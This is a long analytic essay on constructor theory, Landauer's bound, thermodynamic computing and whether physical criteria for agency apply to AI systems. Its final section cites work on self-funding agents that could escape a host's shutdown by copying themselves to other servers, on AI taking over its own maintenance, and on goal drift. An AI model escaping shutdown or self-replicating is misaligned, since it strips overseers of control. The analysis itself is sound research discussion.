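The physicist Eugene Wigner argued that quantum mechanics must be modified to account for self-reproducing organisms. Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, replies that accurate self-reproduction is possible under "no-design laws", laws that do not already contain the design of living things. She sets two conditions for such laws. Plentiful natural materials, such as water, light and small molecules, can perform only a few simple tasks, with limited accuracy, and they cannot by themselves produce a good constructor for anything more complicated. The second condition must rule out only direct production, because Marletto accepts that life began from such materials through a series of crude replicators. A law that made loose atoms copy the arrangement of a nearby bacterium would violate the conditions.

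Her argument uses the example of a car factory.

1. Neither the laws nor the raw materials contain the design of a car, so the factory has to work in smaller steps that are not specific to cars, such as making a handle. These break down further into steps that happen on their own, such as aluminium oxidizing in air.
2. Something has to specify which steps to take and when. The factory therefore has a recipe, which is specific to cars, and machinery that follows it blindly and could follow other recipes.
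3. Both wear out. The factory can rebuild its machinery by following instructions, but if it needed a recipe for making the recipe, it would need another for that one, and so on. It must instead copy the recipe one unit at a time, without interpreting it.
4. Copying sometimes goes wrong, so a lasting recipe needs error correction. For this it must be digital, with forbidden values between the allowed ones. On a continuous scale every value is legitimate, so nothing marks a slightly wrong one as an error.

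Suppose each copy of a number is typically off by 0.05. After 100 rounds of copying on a continuous scale, the total error is typically about 0.5. If the copier instead rounds every result to 0 or 1, a mistake requires a single error ten times the typical size. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of this is less than 10⁻²³ per copy.

In an organism, Marletto calls the recipe the replicator, R, and the machinery the vehicle, V. The vehicle contains a copier and a builder. In a bacterium, R is the DNA, the copier consists of the enzymes that duplicate it, and the builder includes the ribosomes. With N for raw materials and W for waste, reproduction has two phases:

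copying: (R, N) → (R, R, W)

construction: N → (V, W), with the builder following R.

Defects in the old vehicle do not pass to the new one, because the builder works from the recipe. A device that scanned a whole bacterium and reproduced it piece by piece would have no way to tell defects from features, so an example or a drawing of an object is not usually a recipe for making it. A DNA strand can serve as the recipe for another strand, though, because its units are simple enough to count as raw materials.

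The mathematician John von Neumann worked out this two-part arrangement before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Marletto argues that accurate self-reproduction requires it. She also argues that no-design laws permit life to arise, but she does not calculate how likely that is. Natural selection could start with short strands of RNA that copy themselves badly, as long as each kind leaves at least one viable copy on average.

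In *Not everything that can happen does happen*, a review of Marletto's popular book, Ball (2021) objects that biologists can no longer treat genes as replicators or organisms as readouts of genes. This objection applies less to Marletto's technical argument than to the slogan, because on her account genes need a vehicle to copy themselves accurately and do not specify the steps that their surroundings supply.

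### Knowledge without a knower

Marletto calls the information in such a recipe "knowledge", which she defines as information that can act as a constructor and cause itself to remain embodied in physical things. Such knowledge can exist without anyone knowing it, an idea Deutsch takes from the philosopher Karl Popper.

Deutsch uses the legend of Theseus's ship to explain how information can be a constructor. In the legend, the Athenians preserved the ship by replacing each plank as it decayed. To keep its shape right over many generations, they would have needed a plan on a scroll, which they would also have had to keep from decaying. The citizens also died and others took their place. Only the information in the scroll and in the citizens' ideas lasted throughout, so it fits the definition of a constructor better than any of the objects. Those ideas had to include how to persuade the next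 generation to continue the work.

Deutsch says that genes keep themselves, and not variants of themselves, in existence. This suggests testing other cases by asking whether an altered version would have lasted just as well.

A bacterium's gene for an enzyme that digests sugar counts as knowledge, because most changes to it would leave the bacterium with fewer descendants. A stretch of DNA that has no effect on the cell carries information but not knowledge, since the cell would copy any other sequence in its place just as faithfully.

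The pattern of a salt crystal fails to count as knowledge for a different reason. Under ordinary conditions, sodium and chlorine settle into the same arrangement whether or not a crystal is already there, so there is no alternative pattern to copy. But some substances have several crystal forms. In 1998 a new form of the HIV drug ritonavir appeared during manufacture, and traces of it made later batches crystallize in the same way. Read literally, Marletto's definition of knowledge makes the form of the seed crystal one bit of knowledge. She regards crystals as replicators too crude to need special explanation, but her definition does not exclude crude replicators. Even a flame qualifies, since people can swap and copy the attributes "lit" and "unlit", and a lit candle can light others before it burns out.

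A blueprint for a bridge counts as knowledge if engineers keep it because bridges built from it stand up, and if they would discard a version with a dangerous mistake. A forgotten copy in a drawer lasts only because the paper does, and a copy with the mistake would last just as long. Useful information can also cause its own removal, as when a government destroys every copy of the plans for a weapon because the weapon works.

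A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who fails to send ten copies also counts as knowledge under Marletto's definition, which does not require truth. The threat is false, but it leads more people to copy the letter. Deutsch describes knowledge as surviving criticism and testing, so the letter might not qualify among sceptical readers.

A file-compression program counts as knowledge if people correct its faults and copy it because it works. A computer worm qualifies more directly, because it copies itself. An app that comes with every phone but that nobody opens is like the inactive DNA, because its wide distribution has little to do with its contents.

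### What the surroundings contribute

Deutsch's version of the definition requires a "suitable environment". For example, a gene for antibiotic resistance spreads through a population of bacteria exposed to the drug. Without the drug, the same gene may slow the bacteria's growth and die out. The resilience is therefore a property of the gene and its surroundings together.

It is hard to say which surroundings are suitable. Someone could build a machine that looks for one random string of digits and makes a fresh copy whenever an old one decays. The string would last and an altered one would not, so the string would count as knowledge, even though the machine does everything to preserve it. Marletto's conditions exclude laws of physics that favour a particular string, but not machines that do. A defender of the account could count the machine's plans as part of the knowledge, just as a bacterium's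 knowledge includes its genes for ribosomes. The random string would then contribute very little.

Like knowledge, semantic information depends on the surroundings, but it is measured by how well a system survives, whereas knowledge has to preserve itself. The honeybee that dies after stinging is therefore an easier case for constructor theory, because the genes behind the sting persist through the bee's relatives in the colony.

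### Knowledge, goals and minds

A cookery book contains knowledge but has no goals, so having knowledge is not the same as having goals. When a system does have goals, defining knowledge as information that keeps itself in existence usually doesn't identify them. For example, turning a thermostat's dial from 20 degrees to 18 changes its target, but engineers preserve its design equally well at either setting. The definition also doesn't pick out an individual, because billions of bacteria may carry the same gene.

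Deutsch gives people a special role because they create knowledge. He argues that almost every possible transformation would happen only if someone created the knowledge needed to cause it. Marletto (2014), in *Formulating Science in Terms of Possible and Impossible Tasks*, considers humans central to fundamental physics for the same reason.

Deutsch's standard for a general mind is even more demanding. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", rather than mechanically turning motivations into actions or prompts into output. He was responding to a test of general intelligence proposed by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. Bacteria have knowledge in Marletto's sense without choosing their motivations. The definitions of constructor, information and knowledge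 give no way to recognize such a choice, so this part of Deutsch's view is not yet a physical criterion.

### Vagueness, prediction and proposed tests

Critics complain that the theory gives physicists little to work with. In Nautilus' *The End of Reductionism Could Be Nigh. Or Not* (2021), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder calls it "notoriously vague" and points out that physics already deals with what could have happened, for instance in probabilistic weather forecasts. Ball thinks Marletto's theory of knowledge does little more than redefine the word to fit the theory. *Is constructor theory a useful tool for AI alignment*, a LessWrong post, describes an unsuccessful search for tools to import into alignment research. The search turned up only about a dozen papers on the theory, several not explicitly about it.

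Deutsch replies that experiments can test a general principle through the more specific theories that obey or violate it. In the 1920s, energy seemed to disappear when atomic nuclei underwent beta decay. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle carried it away. Deutsch says that physicists would have abandoned both the particle and the conservation of energy if the particle had explained nothing else, but the particle soon accounted for other observations. In *Constructor Theory*, a conversation published by Edge, he adds that science aims to discover what the world is like, not to make predictions. His reply is a reasonable defence of general principles, but it does not help anyone measure how much knowledge a bacterium has.

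Recent work addresses some of the vagueness. In *Constructor theory of time*, Deutsch and Marletto (2025) consider how laws formulated without time can allow for duration and change. This matters for a definition of knowledge as information that keeps itself in existence. *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) gives constructor theorists a rigorous mathematical language for combining processes.

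*Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) reviews the experiments so far. One used single photons to study a kind of irreversibility in which a machine can perform a task repeatedly, but running its dynamics backward need not give a machine that can repeatedly undo the task. The experiment showed that this irreversibility is compatible with the reversible laws of quantum theory, so the result does not favour constructor theory over quantum theory alone.

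They have only outlined experiments on life, and they describe the theory of knowledge as still under development. Their main conjecture is that self-maintaining systems that deteriorate less in noisy conditions must contain more knowledge. To test this, researchers could expose organisms or self-maintaining machines to heat, radiation or chemical disturbance and record how long they last or how accurately they copy themselves. The conjecture has to be limited to self-maintaining systems because granite withstands boiling water better than most bacteria but contains no knowledge.

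The experiment would also need a measure of knowledge, and Marletto and colleagues suggest several proxies. One is the capacity to correct errors, but this would make the conjecture almost true by definition, since correcting errors slows deterioration. Another is algorithmic complexity. If researchers estimated it from genome length, the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* would pose a problem. It survives many times the dose of radiation that kills *E. coli*, yet its genome has only about 3.3 million base pairs, compared with 4.6 million in a common laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

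## Computers: measuring the hardware or the computation

An engineer describes a laptop running a chess program in terms of electrons moving through transistors and a chip warming up, while a programmer describes pieces, possible moves and their scores. Anyone who applies a physical criterion for agency to the program has to choose one of these levels, and the choice can change the verdict. If the laptop simulates a rock instead, the chip may give off as much heat and stay as far from equilibrium, even though nothing in the program pursues a goal. Likewise, a simulated animal can starve while the laptop keeps working normally.

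### What the chip's heat reveals

At 300 kelvin, Landauer's minimum heat for erasing a random bit, kT ln 2, is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

AI systems mostly run on accelerators, processors that specialize in the matrix multiplications neural networks need. According to NVIDIA, which makes them, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin processors can perform 1.4 × 10²¹ four-bit operations a second. Each operation therefore takes

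10⁸ / (1.4 × 10²¹) = 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules,

or about 25 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. For the older Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA gives up to 1,400 watts and 15 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for the chip alone. Both figures assume peak speed, so real programs do worse. An operation may erase more than one bit, but even at ten bits each, Rubin would use more than two million times the minimum.

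The heat a chip gives off depends on the numbers it is processing. For *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues multiplied large matrices on an NVIDIA A100. Matrices of random numbers drew about 398 watts, while matrices that repeated a single value drew about 239 watts. The chip did the same number of multiplications in both cases, but random numbers make more bits flip, and a transistor uses more energy when its input changes. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites later tests in which changing the numbers altered the power by almost 40%.

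In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the power drawn by a machine with two newer NVIDIA processors while a coding agent read files, ran commands and edited software. The processors averaged 785 watts together, or about 390 watts each. This is close to what the random matrices drew, but partly by coincidence, because the processors are different models. A better comparison is the same machine answering chat messages at full load, when its processors drew 802 watts together. Switching from an agent to a chatbot thus changed the combined power of two processors by 17 watts, whereas switching between two multiplications that served no purpose changed the power of one processor by 159 watts.

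The agent used 63 times as much energy as the chatbot per token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at one step. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the machine serving one agent at a time instead of a batch of users, the agent's text continually growing, and the processors sitting idle while its tools ran. On mathematics problems, letting the model reason at length before answering changed the energy per token by less than 1%.

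A recording of power over time would show more. The agent's processors drew about 800 watts while the model was writing and about 150 while a tool was running, and an observer might learn to recognize that pattern. But a program that alternated random multiplications with pauses could produce the same recording.

### The same program with almost no heat

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 leaves three possible pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information and Landauer's bound applies. A Toffoli gate avoids this by keeping the inputs:

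(a, b, 0) → (a, b, a AND b).

Applying the gate again restores the original bits. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) notes that there is no fundamental lower limit on how much energy such gates dissipate.

Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can run any program reversibly by recording every step, copying the answer into blank memory and then running backward to clear the record. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the record can grow as long as the computation. Later methods need less memory but more time, and nobody knows whether a reversible machine can always match an ordinary one in both memory and time.

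The computer still has to erase whatever it does not keep. A chess move takes about 12 bits to write down, six for the starting square and six for the destination. If the program erases each move after playing it, the minimum heat is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per move, however many positions it examined.

Engineers are a long way from this limit. About a dozen research programmes have made test chips that return much of their switching energy to the power supply. One of these chips, Vaire's Ice River, used around 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. According to *RENESIS* (2026), such designs lose speed roughly in proportion to the energy they save, and need extra wiring to undo intermediate results. In *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's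 Thermodynamic Limit*, Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025) cooled a ring of 256 superconducting junctions to 4.2 kelvin and moved bits around it, dissipating less than kT ln 2 per shift. The ring is not yet a computer. It only moves bits and never erases them, so the result does not contradict Landauer's principle.

In principle, two machines could play identical chess while one gave off millions of times as much heat as the other. The minimum heat does not depend on the goal either. Reversing the sign of every score makes the program try to lose. This reversal is one-to-one, so Landauer's bound sets no minimum heat for it. Measuring heat therefore cannot identify what a program is trying to achieve.

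### Costs that depend on the inputs

A more detailed account of the heat might do better than a single total. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, 2023) calls Landauer's bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers", because a machine can reach it only if its designer is free to use any physical process. Real computers have to finish in a limited time, repeat the same cycle at every tick of a clock, and consist of parts that each affect only a few others. Stochastic thermodynamics, the branch of physics that includes Crooks's relation, can calculate how much extra energy these restrictions require.

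With heat in units of kT ln 2 and entropy in bits, the basic equation is

entropy production = heat released − (entropy before − entropy after).

The term in brackets is the Landauer cost. Condon and colleagues explain that this part can be recovered. Slowly squeezing the molecule in Szilard's engine into one half of its box erases a bit, but letting it slowly expand again returns all the work. Entropy production measures the energy that cannot be recovered.

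Wolpert and Kolchinsky (2018), in *Thermodynamics of computing with circuits*, analysed what happens when a gate receives inputs its designer did not plan for. Suppose a designer expects input x with probability q(x) and wants a device that sets every bit to 0. By Condon and colleagues' formula, the best possible device releases log₂(1/q(x)) units of heat on input x, so it releases less heat on inputs the designer considered more likely. The table gives the average heat for two such devices, with the wasted part in brackets.

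| Inputs the designer expected | Actual inputs: 0 and 1 equally common | Actual inputs: 0 nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 equally common | 1 (0) | 1 (0.53) |
| 0 nine times in ten | 1.74 (0.74) | 0.47 (0) |

Each device is perfectly efficient on the inputs its designer expected and wasteful on the others. For a device that erases bits, this mismatch cost is

Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)],

where p(x) is the actual probability of each input.

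Correlations between the parts of a circuit also cause waste. Suppose two bits are always equal and two separate devices erase them. Each device releases one unit of heat, but the pair had only one bit of entropy, so one unit is wasted. A single device that acted on both bits together could avoid this.

Wiring therefore affects the heat even when the answer is the same. Condon and colleagues compared two circuits that check whether n random bits are all 1 and then erase their working. One circuit combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one is left, and its waste heat grows in proportion to n. The other goes through the bits one at a time, and its waste heat stays below a fixed amount however large n is. Both results assume that every gate is ideally tuned and runs infinitely slowly. Real chips waste vastly more.

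These results connect the two levels, because the heat depends on the statistics of the program's variables. But an investigator could learn from the heat only which inputs suit the hardware. A device tuned for data that are mostly zeros would work as well in a payroll program as in a chess program.

### Food that exists only in a program

The other approach is to ignore the chip and apply a criterion to the program's variables. Sowinski and colleagues did this when they measured how much information their simulated forager needed. The food and fuel were numbers in a computer's memory, and the computer used electricity whether the forager ate or starved.

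This arguably counts as semantic information, because the definition requires only probabilities, rules for how states change, and a viability function. The forager has all three, whatever machine it runs on. Its numbers are also stored in physical memory cells, and scrambling them makes the fuel reach zero sooner. Viability doesn't have to involve energy either. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, suggest that for an organism it could be the change in some other resource, such as carbon or phosphorus.

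The case against treating the simulated forager like an organism is that organisms are made of carbon and phosphorus, while the forager's fuel is a number that a programmer labelled fuel. When the forager dies, its memory cells are in as good condition as before, and the programmer can restart it from a saved copy. The comparison of energy used and gained also fails, because information about real food can bring in far more energy than it uses, whereas processing information about simulated food uses real energy and returns none. If the computer is the system that has to survive, scrambling the forager's information has no effect on the computer's survival.

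The mathematics cannot settle this, because the researcher supplies the viability function. For a physical account of agency, the case against seems stronger, because a programmer could rename the fuel "countdown" without changing the calculation, and few people would then say that anything had starved.

It would be harder to dismiss a program that overwrites a forager's data when it runs out of fuel and copies the data of foragers that eat. Information about the food would then help a physical pattern persist. The power would still come from outside, as it does for a virus.

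### Which computation a machine performs

Working at the level of the program raises another problem, because someone has to say which logical state each physical state represents. Take a gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high stands for 1, this is an AND gate. If high stands for 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same device is an OR gate.

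Wolpert and Korbel define what such an interpretation has to satisfy. Let φ(y) be the group of physical states that stand for the logical state y. Over some period, the physics changes the physical states by a rule f, and the computation changes the logical state by a rule g. The system performs the computation if

f(φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(y)) for every y.

If the machine starts in any physical state that stands for the logical state y, it must end in a state that stands for the correct result. No physical state can stand for two logical states.

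They prove that many systems satisfy this kind of condition for infinitely many computations. The proof uses systems that can run any program. If we consider only the starting states that contain one particular program, such a system is a machine for that program.

The definition as it stands requires a computation to give the right result from every starting state. If any interpretation were allowed, a rock might contain a forager, because someone could record the rock's microstates for a thousand seconds and label the first "forager at the start", the next "forager after one step", and so on. Those labels fail the definition because they cover only one history. They also can't be used to measure semantic information, since the researcher has to scramble the forager's information about the food and see whether the forager dies sooner, and the labels don't specify what happens after scrambling.

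A more elaborate set of labels might cover the other histories too, but whoever wrote it would first have to work out what the forager does in each one. The labels would then contain the computation, and the rock would contribute nothing. Wolpert and Korbel propose limiting how much computation the translation may use. For example, its running time could be required to grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They concede that this limit may be too strict when the computation itself needs more time than that.

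The limit excludes the rock but doesn't settle the choice between AND and OR, since both translations are trivial. Some properties don't depend on the labels, though. If an observer swaps "full" and "empty" on the forager's tank, one value of that variable still stops the forager for good, and the forager still reaches that value sooner when its information is scrambled. The result is therefore less arbitrary than it first appears, although a researcher still has to choose which variables to look at, just as they would when studying a bacterium.

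The designer of a computer fixes the translation in advance. This settles what the machine computes, but the answer comes from outside the machine, like the thermostat's target. For brains and cells, researchers sometimes assume that the system is good at a certain task and infer the computation from that. Wolpert and Korbel point out that for most natural systems nobody knows what that task is. The method also cannot discover the system's goal, because it has to assume one.

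Connecting the machine to something else may narrow the choice further. If the gate's output drives a motor, the motor turns when the voltage is high, whatever label anyone gives that voltage. Wolpert and Korbel leave open how much it would help to include such inputs and outputs.

### Computing with thermal noise

An ordinary chip uses signals far stronger than the thermal noise, so the noise rarely flips a bit. Thermodynamic computing instead uses the noise to do the calculation. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) describes small devices whose states fluctuate because of heat, designed so that the fluctuations encode the answer.

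The simplest version relies on thermal equilibrium, where a device is in state x with probability

p(x) ∝ exp(−E(x)/kT).

Suppose an engineer needs random bits that are 1 three times as often as 0. The engineer can make state 0 higher in energy than state 1 by kT ln 3, or about 1.1kT, then let the device settle and read it.

Thermodynamic computers narrow the gap between the hardware and the computation. On an ordinary chip, the entropy of the program's variables accounts for a tiny part of the energy used. In a thermodynamic computer, the variable that carries the answer also exchanges heat with its surroundings, at energies near kT. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that recognizing one handwritten digit would take about 10⁵ kT on such hardware, compared with 5 × 10¹² kT on a digital chip. The digital figure assumes a picojoule for each multiplication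 and addition. At Rubin's peak efficiency, with four-bit numbers, it would be about seven times lower, but still several million times the thermodynamic figure.

So far this is an estimate for hardware that nobody has built. *Generative thermodynamic computing* likewise used calculations and digital simulations to show structure emerging from noise. The heat in such a simulation is a number in a program, and the computer running it gives off far more, so the gap between hardware and computation is as large as it was for the forager. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on how fast, accurate and efficient these devices could be together. To reach those limits, an engineer would have to adjust the device on an ideal schedule, which can't be worked out without already knowing the solution.

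Even a finished device would not reveal a goal. A marble in a bowl also settles into a low-energy state, and the device that favours 1 over 0 does so whatever the two states stand for. If an engineer connects the device to a robot's steering and later swaps the wires, the robot will usually turn the other way, while the device fluctuates as before and gives off the same heat.

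## What each criterion says about AI systems

The boundary around an AI system can enclose only the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a language model (or, for a chess program, the program file). It can instead enclose the running process, which exists only while a computer executes that file, or the whole company, with its staff, data centre and bank account.

Four cases show how much this choice matters. A chess program replies to each of its opponent's moves. A language model answers a single prompt. An AI agent works on a project for days, using tools and keeping notes in files. Another agent has to earn money to pay for its own computing.

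*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grades agents by how far they depend on people. An ordinary agent has a sponsor who pays for everything. An agent becomes self-funding once its expected revenue covers the cost of running the model, buying tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and retrying failed work. It still depends on a host, who can switch it off however much money it has. To escape this dependence, it would have to start copies on other machines faster than anyone took them down. The most independent kind would also revise its own strategies and code.

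Where a cell in the table names a boundary, the system meets the criterion only with that boundary.

| Criterion | Chess program | Model answering one prompt | Agent working for days | Self-funding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissipates free energy | Process or company | Process or company | Process or company | Process or company |
| Acts on feedback | Yes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts at close to the minimum energy | No | No | No | No |
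| Reproduces and performs a work cycle | Company at most | Company at most | Company at most | Company at most |
| Makes and repairs its own parts | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Needs information to keep going | No | No | Process, slightly | Process |
| Has open options as its goal | No | No | No | No |
| Contains knowledge that keeps itself in existence | Program file | Weights | Weights, perhaps notes | Weights, perhaps notes |
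| Reaches a target despite disturbances | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Yes |

Several rows have the same answer for all four cases because they describe the hardware or the company rather than the program. The chips use far more than the minimum energy whatever they compute, and the company and its suppliers maintain the machines whatever software they run.

Whether a language model meets the feedback criterion while answering a single prompt depends on whether the text counts as part of the system or part of its environment. The model writes one token at a time and reads everything written so far before choosing the next. If the system is the weights and the text is its environment, this is feedback, because the model can make a mistake in one line of a calculation and correct it in the next. If the text is part of the system, there is no feedback, because the system receives a prompt and sends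 an answer without observing the answer's effect on the reader.

A self-funding agent that copies itself to new servers reproduces, but like a virus, it relies on its host for energy, and any work cycle takes place in machinery such as the data centre's backup generators. *Instrumental convergence without agency*, an essay that applies constructor theory to AI, likewise treats people and AI together as the system that maintains itself today. Its author thinks the important question is when AI will take over the maintenance. The essay also warns against a coarse checklist that asks only for a stored recipe, a supply of resources and regular upkeep, because a bacterium and a very advanced AI would both pass it.

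An agent that works for days needs some information to keep running, such as the fact that its disk is nearly full. Most of its information about the project doesn't affect whether it will still be running tomorrow. If the owner shut down agents that worked badly, information about the project would help the agent keep running, even though the agent itself would be the same.

Calling this agent an optimizer assumes that its target stays the same. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the earlier text.

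### Measuring a self-funding agent

Suppose an agent starts with $100 and pays $20 a day for computing. Every morning a website lists eight small jobs, but only one of the clients will pay, and the payment is $20. The agent has time for two jobs a day. It can identify the paying client from its observations, so it receives log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of information and always covers its costs.

A researcher now degrades the observations by revealing only which group of listings contains the paying job. The agent tries two jobs from that group. It runs out of money after five unpaid days, so if a fraction q of its days are unpaid, it lasts 5/q days on average.

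| What the agent observes | Bits a day | Chance of being paid | Average time solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact job | 3 | 1 | Unlimited |
| A pair containing it | 2 | 1 | Unlimited |
| A group of four containing it | 1 | 1/2 | 10 days |
| Nothing | 0 | 1/4 | 6.7 days |

When the agent knows the pair, it can do both jobs. Its semantic information is therefore 2 bits a day, and the other bit has no effect on how long it stays solvent. If the owner refilled the account whenever the balance fell to $20, the agent would stay solvent without any information, so its semantic information would be zero.

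Suppose the owner has also asked the agent to translate a manual into one of 16 languages. The agent does this unpaid in the evenings and finishes in four days. The instruction contains 4 bits about the language, none of which affects solvency, because translating into the wrong language would leave the balance unchanged.

If viability means a correct translation at the end of the fourth day, the result reverses. The agent can afford five unpaid days, so it needs no information about the job listings. It needs all 4 bits about the language, because confusing any two languages would sometimes produce the wrong translation.

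| Viability function | Needed information about jobs | Needed information about the language |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency | 2 bits a day | 0 |
| Correct translation | 0 | 4 bits |

Both rows are correct. They show which information serves each outcome, but they do not show which outcome the agent is pursuing.

Researchers could run this test on a real agent by blurring what it sees and tracking its account balance. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or about $168 a week. These figures come from different systems, so they don't show that either one made a profit. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long, and no comprehensive benchmark that measured both revenue and costs.

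### An agent that finishes and stops

Suppose a coding agent has instructions to fix a bug, run the tests and then end its own process. It succeeds within an hour in 95% of runs, and in the rest it keeps trying. If a researcher scrambles its information about the program, it succeeds in only 10% of runs.

If viability is the chance that the process is still running a day later, it is 5% with the correct information and 90% with scrambled information, so the information has a viability value of −0.85. If the operator ends every run at midnight, the information's viability value a day later is zero. In both cases the agent is an effective optimizer, but by this standard its information does not help it keep running.

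Kolchinsky and Wolpert's original choice, negative entropy, gives a third result. If the researcher records only whether the process is running, the entropy is 0.29 bits with the correct information and 0.47 bits with scrambled information. The value of the information is therefore +0.18 bits, even though the process with the correct information reliably shuts down, because negative entropy is higher when the state is more predictable, whether that state is "on" or "off".

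Self-maintenance is a poor test of whether an AI system is dangerous. An agent could delete a hospital's records and then shut itself down, and it could do this harm without needing to survive, earn money or copy itself.

### Recent proposals aimed at AI

Some recent proposals try to define agency or intelligence in terms that apply directly to AI. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* sorts systems by how they turn an input I into a response R:

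Class I: R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t)

Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

Class III: R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t, where T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t).

A Class I system only scales its input by a factor α and adds noise ε. A Class II system transforms the input by a fixed rule T, and its response may depend on earlier inputs. In Class III, the system's own responses change T according to a second rule, G. Under the proposal, an agent must belong to Class III, but a Class III system need not be an agent.

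The researchers simulated a thermostat, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past inputs) and a memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity. They repeatedly reversed the input and measured how far the output lagged behind. The thermostat had no lag, the ordinary memristor had a small, constant lag, and the adaptive memristor's lag kept growing. The adaptive memristor is in Class III, so the condition does not exclude much.

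A chess program with fixed rules for scoring positions falls into Class II. A language model is harder to place because its weights stay fixed while it answers, but its own words become part of the text it reads and can change how it treats what comes next. The model is in Class III if that text counts as part of the rule, and in Class II if it counts as input. The adaptive memristor has the same ambiguity, since its sensitivity also changes according to fixed equations. The researchers place recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, in Class III, but they did not test a language model.

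*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* defines intelligence as

χ = W_causal / I_irr.

W_causal is the work the agent's actions set off in its surroundings, beyond what would have happened if it had been passive. I_irr is the information the agent processes irreversibly, measured in nats. Suppose a program opens a dam by changing one bit, releasing a million tonnes of water that falls 100 metres. The program sets off about 10¹² joules of work. The same program would score almost nothing if the reservoir were empty.

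The theory can restrict the numerator to work that serves a goal, but someone has to specify the goal. It also proposes finding the agent's boundary automatically, by searching for the boundary and internal description that maximize both χ and a second ratio, goal-directed work per nat of information preserved. The paper calls this second ratio consciousness, in a strictly operational sense. The calculation depends on the goal, so a different goal could produce a different boundary. The paper's main results are mathematical derivations, not measurements of AI systems.

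*Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026) defines an "algorithmic agent" as a system that models the world, scores outcomes and plans. The system must also contain the structure that keeps it going. An ordinary AI agent falls short of this definition to the extent that people keep it running, and a self-funding agent comes closer.

The argument relies on a theorem in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), which calls a regulator good if it makes some readout of the world easier to describe:

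Δ = K(readout without the regulator) − K(readout with it) > 0.

K is again Kolmogorov complexity. A thermostat turns a fluctuating series of temperatures into a steady one, so Δ is positive. Under the theorem, larger values of Δ favour pairs in which regulator and world share more algorithmic information, which the paper treats as the regulator containing a model of the world. Not every useful AI system is a regulator in this sense, since an agent that fills an empty file with a novel makes the file harder to describe.

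Ruffini and Castaldo (2026) treat agency as a matter of degree in *Pattern, Persist*, a short version of the argument. They say hurricanes and thermostats also carry models, but a cell's model captures more, can change in more ways and retains changes for longer. They conclude that alignment means designing the environment that selects agents' objectives, instead of finding one correct objective. The parts of a lasting system need not share a goal, and their example is a predator and its prey. The example also shows the proposal's weakness, because an ecosystem can last for ages while the predators go on eating the prey, and people want more from alignment than the survival of the system they belong to.

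Djordjevic explicitly treats the standard of success as a parameter, which could be survival for an organism or an assigned goal for an AI system. The proposed measure counts only the information a system's internal model holds about things relevant to that standard. In a toy calculation, one agent learned a rule and another memorized every case, including an irrelevant detail. Both performed perfectly in training, and each held one useful bit. Across 1,000 environments with varying amounts of irrelevant detail, the rule learner scored 1.00 for adaptive reach and the memorizer 0.54. The number of useful bits was therefore not enough to predict which agent would cope better with new conditions.

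LuValle and colleagues tested their measures of information exchange on cellular automata and simple controllers. They warn against assuming that an agent must retain the effects of a disturbance, since a system may erase them when it corrects an error. For example, an AI agent that restored a damaged file would erase the effects of the damage.

### Goal-directedness without thermodynamics

Behavioural researchers have gone further in testing real language models. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) is a useful comparison because its measure ignores energy, hardware and survival. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system does.

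Imagine a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each with probability one half. It goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The measure compares a prediction based on the supposed goal with a random guess. For a single decision with n possible actions, it is

MEG = maximum over β of the average of [ln p_β(action) − ln(1/n)],

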